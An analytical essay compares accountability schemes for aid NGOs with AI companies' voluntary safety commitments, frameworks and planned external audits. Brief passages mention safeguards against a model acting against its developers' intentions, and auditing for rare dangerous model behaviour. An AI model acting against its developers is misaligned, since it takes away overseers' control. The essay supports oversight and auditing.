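The INGO (international NGO) Accountability Charter required more of its members than the code did. Eleven organisations, including Amnesty International, Greenpeace, Oxfam and Save the Children, adopted it in June 2006, according to the history published by the Charter's organisation, now called Accountable Now. Each member paid an annual fee of €1,000 to €25,000 and filed a yearly report covering 36 facts about itself and 20 performance indicators. A panel of independent experts read each report, commented on the gaps, and checked the following year whether the member had met the targets it had set itself. The Charter's organisation published the reports and comments online and could expel a member that failed to report without a good reason.

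For *The Regulation of International NGOS*, Crack (2017) interviewed 26 people about the Charter between August and November 2014. Sixteen worked for 11 of its 18 members, and the other ten had helped to run it. Thirteen of the sixteen said their organisation had joined partly to fend off criticism from donors, journalists or political opponents. Thirteen also valued what they learned from other members.

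Six credited the panel's comments with real improvements. One organisation set up an anonymous web channel for whistleblowers within two years of the panel's feedback. Its interviewee thought the organisation would have reviewed its anti-corruption policies eventually, but that the panel had made the review urgent. Several members with no environmental mission began cutting their carbon emissions, and some credited Greenpeace with getting them to take the subject seriously. The panel seems to have been good at getting organisations to prioritise neglected tasks, especially when nobody inside the organisation opposed them.

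Three interviewees doubted that the feedback had changed anything important. No major donor required membership, and hardly anyone outside the organisations read the reports. One interviewee wondered whether the exercise counted as accountability if only four people had read the result. In terms of the compliance condition, members had little to lose from a poor report because almost nobody would notice it.

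The organisations kept paying anyway, which Crack takes as a sign that shared values matter alongside self-interest. A less flattering explanation is that membership helped them answer critics. An Amnesty interviewee described citing the Charter when governments questioned the organisation's legitimacy, and the reports only had to exist to serve that purpose. Crack also warns that the interviewees had an interest in making their organisations look accountable, since many of them had worked on the decision to join or on the reports themselves.

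*GRI Sustainability Reporting by INGOs* (Traxler, Greiling and Hebesberger, 2018) is less favorable to the members. The Charter had helped to create an NGO version of the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, which large companies use for their sustainability reports. The study checked the latest report from each of the 18 members for 112 items from the standard. A member got the point for an item if its report covered the item or explained why it did not apply.

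The 18 members scored 37.5 per cent on average. They scored 99 per cent on the effectiveness of their programmes, 15 per cent on their environmental effects and 4 per cent on human rights, on which only one member reported anything. Several members campaign on the environment or human rights and press companies and governments to disclose more.

Sixteen of the 18 scored between 31 and 36 per cent, a narrow range for organisations as different as Greenpeace and World Vision. The most likely reason is that the Charter required only the lowest of the standard's three levels of reporting, and almost all members stopped there. They left most of a standard they had helped to create unused. Traxler and colleagues observe that critics could see this as building a façade. But an omission from a report does not prove bad conduct, because an agency may treat its staff well and never write about it.

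Around 2023 Accountable Now dropped even this minimum requirement, making its reporting framework optional after members said it no longer suited their resources or their other reporting duties. Members can now send the panel policies and reports they have already written. They did not have to break the reporting rule, because they persuaded Accountable Now to relax it.

Earlier interviews about the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership and Sphere had similar results. Between 2011 and 2013, Crack spoke to 34 people responsible for accountability at 14 large agencies. The interviewees credited the two schemes with particular reforms, including Oxfam's complaint mechanisms and a policy at the medical charity Merlin for protecting vulnerable people, but were less sure that the schemes had helped agencies answer to the communities they served. Finding out whether people in a camp trust the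 complaint channel takes a different kind of study from checking that an agency has a written policy.

The sponsors' own surveys deserve more suspicion. The Partnership asked 756 aid workers to rate their organisations' accountability, and approval was 78.5 per cent among staff of certified agencies, compared with 36.6 per cent among staff of agencies with no link to the Partnership. Crack points out that the result is only a correlation, and sees a problem in the Partnership running the survey itself. The INGO Accountability Charter's *Survey on the Excellence of CSO Accountability* (2016) has the same conflict of interest, since the Charter depended on fees from the kind of organisation it was assessing.

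### Scoring the White House promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into a test, as the Gujarat evaluators had done with a loosely worded code. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and scored 16 companies on them, including Apple, which had joined the first 15 in July 2024. A company got the point for an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

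Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree half the time, so the scores can separate a strong company from a weak one but are too rough to rank companies with similar scores.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026 are in the study. Their scores average about 71 per cent, and the lowest is Nvidia's, at 50 per cent.

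| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research social harms | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models before release, with outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guard model weights | 17% or 23% |

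The top score overstates how well the industry did, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got their marks for having nothing to label. But the eight that did still averaged 84 per cent, higher than the score for any other promise. Most of the eight were already working on a shared technical standard for labelling content, and six sat on the steering committee of the coalition that writes it, so the promise committed them to continuing work they had begun together.

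Signatories scored lowest on guarding model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment because it scores the data company Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another. Secrecy may explain part of the low score under either average, since a company with good defences has a reason not to describe them. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence on two of the three points, so a company can apparently publish something useful without helping thieves.

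Eight companies showed no sign of a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in their AI systems. Such a scheme works only if people know about it, so secrecy cannot explain the poor score in this area.

The study is most informative where it compares parts of the same promise. Companies did the parts that were easy or good for business far more often than the parts that could embarrass or delay them. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also advertising, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing good practice, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Seven showed that they tested their models internally for dangerous behaviour, but only two of those covered every risk on the White House list.

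Vague wording raised some scores. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children without saying how, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta received the point for child protection because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The companies' own accounts were sometimes even more generous. Salesforce claimed to have kept the promise about outside reports, citing its existing reward scheme for software bugs, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI.

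The study has no figures from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments, so the gap is weak evidence that signing early made a company more careful.

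The White House could have collected figures from before and after the commitments, but Wang and colleagues found that it had set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. The researchers recommend precise promises tailored to each kind of company, with public progress reports, for instance after six months. The 2026 accord adds outside auditors but does not require anyone to publish their findings.

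### An expert panel grades nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

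No company got more than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the best grade there was a D+.

These grades measure how closely a company follows what the experts consider good practice, not whether it kept its promises. But the evidence does allow one direct test of that. Seven of the nine companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not when the institute stopped collecting evidence, sixteen months after the deadline, and neither had faced a formal penalty.

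The institute doing the scoring has a stake here too. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the people who grade it. These two indicators are unlikely to turn a B into a D, but outsiders can't work out their effect because the experts chose their own weights and their grades are secret.

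Google DeepMind objected to the 2025 edition on other grounds, saying that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. The institute concedes much of this, acknowledging that it cannot verify companies' claims. It also did not try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose so little. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, with Meta further down. But the two studies may agree because both reward companies that publish a lot.

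### Promises rewritten in 2026

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their danger thresholds. Scoring a company against its current rules would not reveal these changes, because the company complies again as soon as it changes its rules.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Whether the company considers a delay now depends partly on where its competitors stand. In exchange, the new version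 offers more disclosure through regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of some of those reports.

Anthropic's defence is that a careful developer that stops alone leaves development to careless ones, which could make the world less safe. One member of the institute's panel replied that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic may well be right about the effects of pausing alone, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when rivals were already racing, and it made the promise anyway. The difference was that keeping the promise had become harder, as in the earlier hypothetical of a rival's launch, though Anthropic amended its rule openly instead of breaking it.

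Its competitors had moved in the same direction. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Panel members judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Once several companies have such clauses, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the least careful company sets the standard for all.

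Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, and treated it as the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. The dispute was about how to read the rule, which had not changed. If the allegation was correct, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

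OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, it said the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to work alone for long periods, and it did not think the evidence showed that this model had both.

The rule's wording can support either side. OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided what the rule meant, all while preparing a product for sale. Only California's attorney general can take the matter to court under the act. But the critics could make their case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its reasons for not applying the safeguards.

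### Costly restraint

AI companies have also made sacrifices, sometimes when no rule required them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic did this to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

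Anthropic's training delay counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible, but it is hard to say how strongly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because one company's pause can do so little. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic had also removed its binding pause rule nine months earlier, so its leaders could end the delay early without breaking their framework. Their decision to delay is therefore not evidence that a written promise held them to it.

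Other cases fit the same pattern. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then offered the public a version with stronger safeguards in June. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, to run more safety tests. It checked altered versions against the thresholds in its framework and released the model that August. Each company gave up some revenue or publicity for a few weeks or months and decided for itself when it had done enough.

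The clearest example of a company keeping to a stated limit despite the consequences is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, as the Pentagon had demanded. The company refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. But a company that keeps to its limits in a negotiation may still be unable to check what the customer does afterwards. When journalists later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

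Companies have been more cautious about promising to pause development in future. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, all these statements are conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. None of the statements defines what would start or end a pause.

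### Which promises AI companies are likely to keep

If these studies are a good guide, all or nearly all of the six companies in the White House accord will announce an internal team, an outside auditor and a technical roadmap by 31 December 2026 or soon after. Each step ends in a public statement, costs little compared with training a model, and would be noticed if it were missing. Nvidia and xAI are the most likely to lag. Nvidia had the weakest 2023 record of the five companies that Wang and colleagues scored, and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026 after doing so in previous years.

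The work behind the announcements will probably be much patchier. Auditors are more likely to get documents and a finished model than open access to how a company protects its weights or monitors its own staff, since companies have shown the least in those areas. Some companies may do this work well without publicizing it. Others may do only the minimum that the accord's vague term "critical areas" allows, as most of the Charter's members did with their reports. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two groups apart, which is a reason to look at audit scores as well as published documents.

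Promises to stop are the least reliable. A company that nears its own threshold while a rival prepares a release is more likely to rewrite the threshold, or decide that it does not apply, than to cross it openly. Anyone who wants to judge the accord in two years will therefore need a copy of what each company publishes this winter, so that they can score the company against that version. The strongest evidence against this prediction would be a company that holds back a finished model for months because of a written rule while a competitor sells an equally capable one.

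## Audit scores: what certification measured and changed

The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI) has scored aid agencies against the Core Humanitarian Standard for about ten years. Its auditors visit an agency's projects and talk to the people there, so they can learn some of what published documents leave out. The scores are probably the best figures available on whether certification changes an agency, but HQAI did most of the analysis itself, so the findings need careful reading.

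### How an audit works

An agency applying to HQAI decides how much of its work to submit for audit. It can submit only its emergency relief, or add its long-term development work and advocacy. World Vision's independent verification, for example, covers only its large-scale emergency responses, according to the client list in HQAI's *Audit Reports*.

The agency first scores itself in a desk review, which helps the auditors spot likely weaknesses. At least two auditors then review documents and conduct head-office interviews before sampling country programmes and projects, some on site and others remotely. For these samples, they speak to local staff, partner organisations and community members. HQAI's *FAQ* promises that nobody will be able to trace a finding back to the person who supplied it.

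The auditors compare what they learned from documents, staff and communities, and score the agency from 0 to 4 on every requirement. The 2014 edition of the standard had 62 requirements and the 2024 edition has 50. HQAI began using the 2024 edition for initial and renewal audits in the second quarter of 2025. All the scores discussed below come from the 2014 edition.

| Score | Meaning | Effect on a certificate |
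|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency does not work towards the requirement | No certificate, or immediate suspension |
| 1 | It makes efforts, but not systematically | It must fix the problem by a deadline |
| 2 | It makes systematic efforts but misses some key points | None, though the auditors note the issue |
| 3 | It fully meets the requirement | None |
| 4 | It goes beyond the requirement | None |

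A single gap can lower the score for an entire requirement. For example, an agency that tells people about its programme but does not systematically tell them how its staff should behave can get a 1. But when auditors check a point with communities, they look for a "general trend" and do not expect everyone to confirm it.

An agency that scores 1 has to find the cause of the problem and correct it across the organisation, not only at the site where the auditors noticed it. If it misses the deadline, the failure automatically becomes major, and a cluster of minor failures can also count as major. An agency can still hold a certificate while falling short on several requirements, as long as none of the failures is major and it fixes them on time.

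The certificate lasts three years. HQAI's *CHS Certification* describes a shorter, mostly remote audit in each year between full audits, in which auditors check whether the agency has dealt with its earlier weaknesses. A renewal audit as thorough as the first then starts a new cycle. HQAI publishes a summary of each audit and gives the full report only to the agency.

### How often agencies lose their certificates

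In July 2026 HQAI listed about 50 organisations as certified, though the expiry dates listed for a few had already passed. It had suspended Fundación Tierra de Paz's certificate in March 2026 and withdrawn the International Blue Crescent Relief and Development Foundation's in November 2020. The list shows the COAST Foundation's certificate as cancelled since May 2023 but doesn't include a reason. HQAI had also removed two organisations from independent verification, in 2021 and 2025.

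The list shows only one withdrawal in about a decade, but it understates how often HQAI has acted. It gives each organisation's current status, so a suspension no longer appears once the agency gets its certificate back. The Catholic agency CAFOD has a "reinstatement report" from 2019 in its files, but its entry shows only that the certificate is valid until March 2027. HQAI doesn't list the applicants it refused, so outsiders cannot work out how many agencies fail at the first attempt. Agencies that expect to fail can also choose independent verification, which has no pass mark, or not apply at all.

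HQAI reversed the most fully documented suspension after an appeal. In August 2023 its auditors recorded a major failure at the ACT Alliance, a coalition of church-based agencies, and HQAI suspended the coalition's certificate. The coalition appealed within two weeks. HQAI's *Lessons Learned from ACT Alliance Appeal* recounts that its Advisory and Complaints Board sided with the coalition, and that HQAI reinstated the certificate and amended the audit report that November. The episode shows that HQAI will suspend a prominent client and that it can suspend one wrongly.

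Only the audited agency has this right of appeal. HQAI's *Complaints & Appeals* lets outsiders complain about the conduct of HQAI's people and, through a separate route, submit observations about an agency's work. Neither route lets a community contest a decision to certify the agency that serves it. Pressure on the auditor to reverse a decision therefore comes mainly from agencies that want a more favorable one.

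Agencies also dislike having their suspensions published. The accountancy firm KPMG reviewed the scheme for the CHS Alliance, and interviewees from every group it consulted thought publishing suspensions might be counterproductive (*CHS Alliance Verification Scheme*, 2019). The risk of a public suspension may keep some agencies from applying, but a suspension that nobody heard about would do an agency little harm.

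### Who pays the auditor

An audit costs between 25,000 and 75,000 Swiss francs, according to *Improving the Accessibility of CHS Verification Scheme for National Actors* (Schenkenberg van Mierop, Baudot Queguiner and colleagues, 2023), a review of the scheme for the research group HERE-Geneva. The subsidy fund can cover up to 90 per cent of the cost for agencies that qualify.

HQAI gets more than half of its income from governments, several of which use its audits to decide whom to fund. HQAI's *2023 in Numbers* (2024) reports income of 2.43 million francs, of which 1.12 million came from services. Governments gave another 0.91 million in general grants and 0.40 million for the subsidy fund. Britain was the largest general donor, with 0.42 million. HQAI therefore depends less on its clients for money than an ordinary commercial auditor does.

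KPMG reported in 2019 that HQAI had agreements with about 40 organisations and would need about 220 to manage without donor money. KPMG also saw a risk that hosting the subsidy fund would damage HQAI's credibility, because HQAI could appear to be paying for its own services.

HQAI has no competitor, which KPMG considered another weakness because the whole scheme depends on one small body. But the monopoly also prevents an agency that dislikes its auditor's findings from switching to a more lenient firm, an advantage KPMG did not discuss.

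### Agencies score themselves higher than auditors do

The main study of the scores is the *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study*, published as an interim report in February 2024. It covers 89 audit reports on 43 organisations (26 certified and 17 in independent verification) and self-assessments by 104 organisations, some of which may be among the 43.

On average, self-assessment scores were about 20 per cent higher than scores from initial verification audits and 10 per cent higher than those from initial certification audits. The gap was widest on complaints, at 39 per cent for verification and 25 per cent for certification. The published summary also gives an overall gap of 10.5 per cent, which looks too low. Weighting the two average gaps by the number of agencies, 17 verified and 26 certified, gives about 14 per cent.

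The gap compares groups of agencies, not an agency's own score with an auditor's score for the same agency, so it doesn't measure how much agencies overrate themselves. The scales also differ. Self-assessment uses four points, from "very poorly" to "outstandingly", while HQAI's auditors use the scale in the table above. HQAI and the CHS Alliance also left the community and partner surveys out of the self-assessment scores, so these scores reflect staff opinion and a review of the agency's documents. In 2019, before the Alliance changed its self-assessment method, KPMG found no large difference between the average scores of the scheme's options.

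The gap for complaints is still informative because it is much larger than the general gap, and differences in the scales would presumably raise scores on all nine commitments by similar amounts. Staff can easily confirm that a complaint channel exists, whereas an auditor also asks the people meant to use it. Staff seem to be poor judges of the parts of their work that depend on what outsiders know or dare to do.

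### Scores rise between audits

Audited agencies improved on every commitment from one audit to the next. Between the initial and mid-term audits, scores rose by an average of 10 per cent for agencies in independent verification, which had started lower, and 4 per cent for certified ones. Certified agencies gained more between the mid-term and renewal audits, perhaps because improvement plans take time to work, or because agencies could lose their certificate at a renewal audit.

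Complaint handling had the lowest average score of any commitment at every stage and under every option. At the initial audits, it was the only commitment to average below 2, the minimum score for conformity. Certified agencies later averaged above 2, but those in independent verification were still below it at mid-term.

HQAI's *Improvement of audit scores* covers 12 organisations that had an initial audit and a first renewal audit three years later. It reports an average gain of 13 per cent across the nine commitments and 14.5 per cent on an index of safeguarding requirements. Complaint handling started at 1.6 and rose by 22 per cent, the largest gain of any commitment. Coordination with other agencies started at 2.7 and rose by 6.2 per cent.

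HQAI presents the gain on complaints as a striking example of what audits achieve, but it does not give the final score. That is easy to calculate:

**1.6 × 1.22 ≈ 1.95**

After three years of paid outside audits, the average agency in this group still scored slightly below the threshold of 2 on complaints. The starting figure is rounded, so the true average could be slightly above 2. An agency can keep its certificate with a score of 1.95, since only a major failure removes it. By the same calculation, the average score on coordination reached about 2.87.

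### What the scores prove

The rising scores show that agencies respond to auditors' findings, but not that certification caused all of the improvement, because HQAI has no comparison group of similar unaudited agencies. Many of these audits happened while the whole sector was tightening its safeguarding rules after public scandals, so unaudited agencies may have improved too. The same doubt applied to the falling emissions of Responsible Care's members.

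The agencies in the study also chose to take part, paid for auditors and set staff aside for months of work, so their managers probably cared more about the standard than most. Some of the average gain may come from agencies dropping out. The study has 26 initial certification audits but only 13 renewals, and 17 initial verification audits but nine at mid-term. Many agencies had not reached the later audit yet, but if the weaker ones left, the average would have risen without any agency improving. KPMG found in 2019 that only nine of 13 certified agencies in its survey planned to renew.

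HQAI and the Alliance used a statistical test to try to separate the effect of audits from other influences. An agency's place in the audit cycle was associated with its scores, while its size, budget, head office location and choice of auditor were not. The annex gives the statistical significance of each factor but not the size of its effect. Because the number of audits rises with time in this data, the test also cannot separate the effect of a third audit from that of three more years of experience.

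The study reports that agencies became more accountable to affected people, their partners and their own staff. This adds less than it seems to, because the researchers built all three measures from the same indicators as the audit scores, so the measures have to rise when the scores do.

Two of the three researchers worked for HQAI, one as an auditor and the other in quality assurance, and the third was an independent statistician. They had planned a final version for June 2024, with interviews and a survey, if money allowed. HQAI's later figures refer to the joint study but cover only scores. The researchers had an interest in a good result, but they also published unflattering findings. HQAI's clients got a failing average score on complaints, which suggests that HQAI was not simply trying to please them.

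The deeper limit is that the scores describe only how an agency works, including its policies, training, checks and habits. HQAI samples enough projects to see whether staff follow them, but says in its FAQ that certification cannot guarantee an agency is free of wrongdoing. A higher safeguarding score means an agency is better prepared to prevent and respond to abuse, but no one has shown that fewer people were abused as a result.

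Several agencies told KPMG that certification audits focused too much on policies and procedures and gave them too little feedback on what communities thought. The 2024 study found no link between scores and the number of community members interviewed. A few interviews may be enough to get the score right, or communities' answers may seldom change it. KPMG also warned that national organisations with close ties to their communities could miss out on certification because they lacked formal structures.

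### Donors give the certificate a price

For years, certification did little to bring in funding. Members told KPMG that verification had improved their work but had no significant effect on their funding, and KPMG's report includes a description of certification as "costing more, but you get less". By May 2019, three years after the scheme began, only 53 organisations had completed any of its verification options, and 19 of them held certificates.

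Uptake was still slow in late 2022. Schenkenberg van Mierop and colleagues counted 133 organisations that had used at least one verification option, but only about two dozen with certificates. Full members of the CHS Alliance must verify themselves within two years of joining, but fewer than half of its 170 members had completed any form of verification. Another 56 were in the middle of a self-assessment. One organisation described spending six months uploading documents. Several international NGOs said they had hired auditors only because a donor or a funding consortium had asked them to.

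More donors now ask for certification or another form of verification. *External Endorsement & Recognition of CHS and CHS Verification*, a list of donor rules dated June 2026, shows that Luxembourg funds only certified organisations. Denmark's foreign ministry requires either certification or independent verification for its main partnerships, as do the Dutch Relief Alliance and Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee. Germany accepts any of the three CHS verification options to shorten its own checks. Sweden will pay up to 80 per cent of a Swedish organisation's certification costs. The UN's humanitarian coordination office plans to test audits as a substitute for its own assessments, after finding that audits could at least partly answer 90 per cent of its questions.

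Britain's foreign and development ministry, the FCDO, has simplified its checks on certified applicants for development grants, according to its guidance (FCDO, 2025). HQAI, the auditor, says in its *CHS certification passport* that the time saved makes the certificate more valuable, and hopes other funders will follow.

These rules affect the compliance condition because an agency that loses its certificate now risks losing a grant, or at least has to go through the longer checks again. The number of certified organisations has roughly doubled since late 2022. Donor acceptance is a likely reason, although HQAI has also cut costs and trained local auditors.

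A donor that relies on a certificate may look less closely at the agency. If HQAI misses a problem, several governments may miss it too, when previously one of them might have caught it. Some national organisations also worry that the standard will become a condition imposed by Western donors. An agency that joins only to qualify for grants has a strong incentive to aim for the lowest passing score.

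### What an AI company's auditor would need

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. If the aid record is a guide, those auditors will judge the companies more harshly than the companies' own teams do, and the two assessments should differ most on how the companies handle warnings from outsiders. Scores should improve at the second audit, mostly on whatever the auditors checked at the first, but that would not show that the models had become safer.

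The accord leaves an AI auditor in a weaker position than HQAI on almost every point.

| | CHS certification | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The agency applies, but HQAI is the only one available | The company |
| Who pays | The agency, with government grants to HQAI | The company that hires the auditor |
| Who decides what the auditor sees | The agency sets the scope and the auditors pick the sites | Not stated |
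| What the public sees | A summary and the certificate's status | Nothing required |
| Who checks the auditor | An accreditation body, every year | Nobody named |
| What follows a serious failure | HQAI refuses, suspends or withdraws the certificate | A report to the company's board committee |

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants the organisation it audits to hire it again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

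The six companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum could collect the money, but it should not choose the auditors because it is the companies' own industry group. Government funding of the kind HQAI receives would also make auditors' income depend less on pleasing their clients, provided the officials who award it do not also have a stake in favorable findings about AI.

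HQAI's auditors choose which projects to sample in the countries an agency declares. An AI auditor would similarly need a complete list of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, and the right to choose among them. Otherwise the company could submit only its most carefully tested product. The accord would allow this because it doesn't define "critical areas."

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that a serious audit requires deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditor. An HQAI audit resembles the lower end of this scale. It may be good enough to judge whether an agency usually gives people the information they need, where a "general trend" is a sensible test.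 But it is a poor way to find rare events, such as a model that behaves dangerously once in a hundred thousand tasks or an employee who copies its weights.

AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than most aid agencies, because a full audit report could help an attacker. HQAI's compromise would still work for them. The auditor could publish what it examined, what the company refused to show it and whether it found a serious failure. It could send the details to the board committee and a government body. Unlike HQAI, it should also keep past failures listed after the company has fixed them. Publishing the names of clients that never passed would be useful too.

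HQAI has held accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certifying bodies, since December 2018. An accreditor checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial, and can stop it from working under the accreditor's name. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), for example, fully suspended 19 organisations between April and June 2026, two of them certification bodies, and withdrew accreditation from three, according to UKAS's *Sanctions*.

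American politicians and companies are now arguing over whether AI evaluators should need a licence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, that would not require one. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The part Anthropic agreed to rewrite concerns overriding state laws, not licensing.

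One practical argument against licensing is that few people can test a frontier model well. A slow licensing office might also shut out small research groups that find problems the large firms miss. KPMG reported that training an auditor at HQAI took two years, which suggests that expertise takes time to build. Experts also lack agreed ways to measure some of the main dangers, so a licence might certify skill in tests that don't work.

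Without licensing or accreditation, a company can hire almost anyone and call the result an independent audit. A reasonable compromise would let any qualified group test models and publish its findings, but only audits by accredited firms that do no other business with the client would count towards the accord. Accreditors could start by checking for conflicts of interest, secure data handling and honest reporting, which they can do before scientists agree on how to measure loss of control.

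The accord has no certificate, so its auditors cannot fail a client by withholding one. They can only report a failed control to the board committee. A determined committee could do a lot with that report, but its members also answer to shareholders, who may want the release to stay on schedule.

As first drafted, California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm, making a certificate valuable in roughly the way Luxembourg's rule does for aid agencies. But a bad audit would also have done more damage, because people harmed by a wrongly certified model might have found it harder to win compensation.

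Government purchasing carries less of that danger. An agency buying AI services could require a current audit from an accredited firm. If the auditor reported a serious failure, the agency could suspend new orders until the same auditor confirmed that the company had fixed it. The agency should also keep running its own tests, because if the audit replaced every other check, nobody would notice when the auditor was wrong.

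## What the official inquiry into Oxfam in Haiti found

Whereas an audit samples an agency's work and scores its usual practices, an official inquiry reconstructs a known failure from letters, emails and reports that the agency never meant to publish. The best-documented case in the aid sector is the inquiry into Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation, by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission considered more than 7,000 items of evidence. It published its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2019), on 11 June 2019, together with a review of Oxfam's safeguarding by the consultancy iNEQE.

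### From the earthquake to the dismissals

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 killed more than 220,000 people in Haiti and left over 1.5 million homeless. Oxfam's team there grew from about 100 people to 550 by August, and the charity raised $98 million for a three-year programme. By June 2010, senior leaders knew of "underlying behavioural issues" among some staff, according to inquiry findings quoted by Devex. In early 2011, Oxfam received emails alleging that aid workers were sexually exploiting women and children in the camps. It judged the emails malicious and did not act on them, The National reports.

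The case that Oxfam did investigate began on 12 July 2011, according to a timeline in Oxfam GB's *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee*, which it gave to British MPs in 2018. A senior employee told the charity's loss prevention team that some expatriate staff were regularly using prostitutes in Oxfam accommodation, and also alleged sexual harassment, fraud, negligence and nepotism. Another senior employee then reported that the country director, who ran the Haiti programme, had used prostitutes in the residence Oxfam paid for.

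Oxfam dealt with the director first. Three investigators spent four days in Haiti covertly investigating the claims, according to passages of their report that The Independent published. They recorded that the director admitted using prostitutes in the residence and offered to resign. Oxfam agreed to a "phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated with the rest of the investigation, and he left on 24 August.

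Over the following weeks the investigators interviewed 40 witnesses. Three of the staff under investigation threatened one of them (GBH, 2018). Oxfam dismissed four people, and three others, including the director, resigned. The grounds included using prostitutes on Oxfam premises, bullying, downloading pornography and, for the human resources manager, failing to protect staff.

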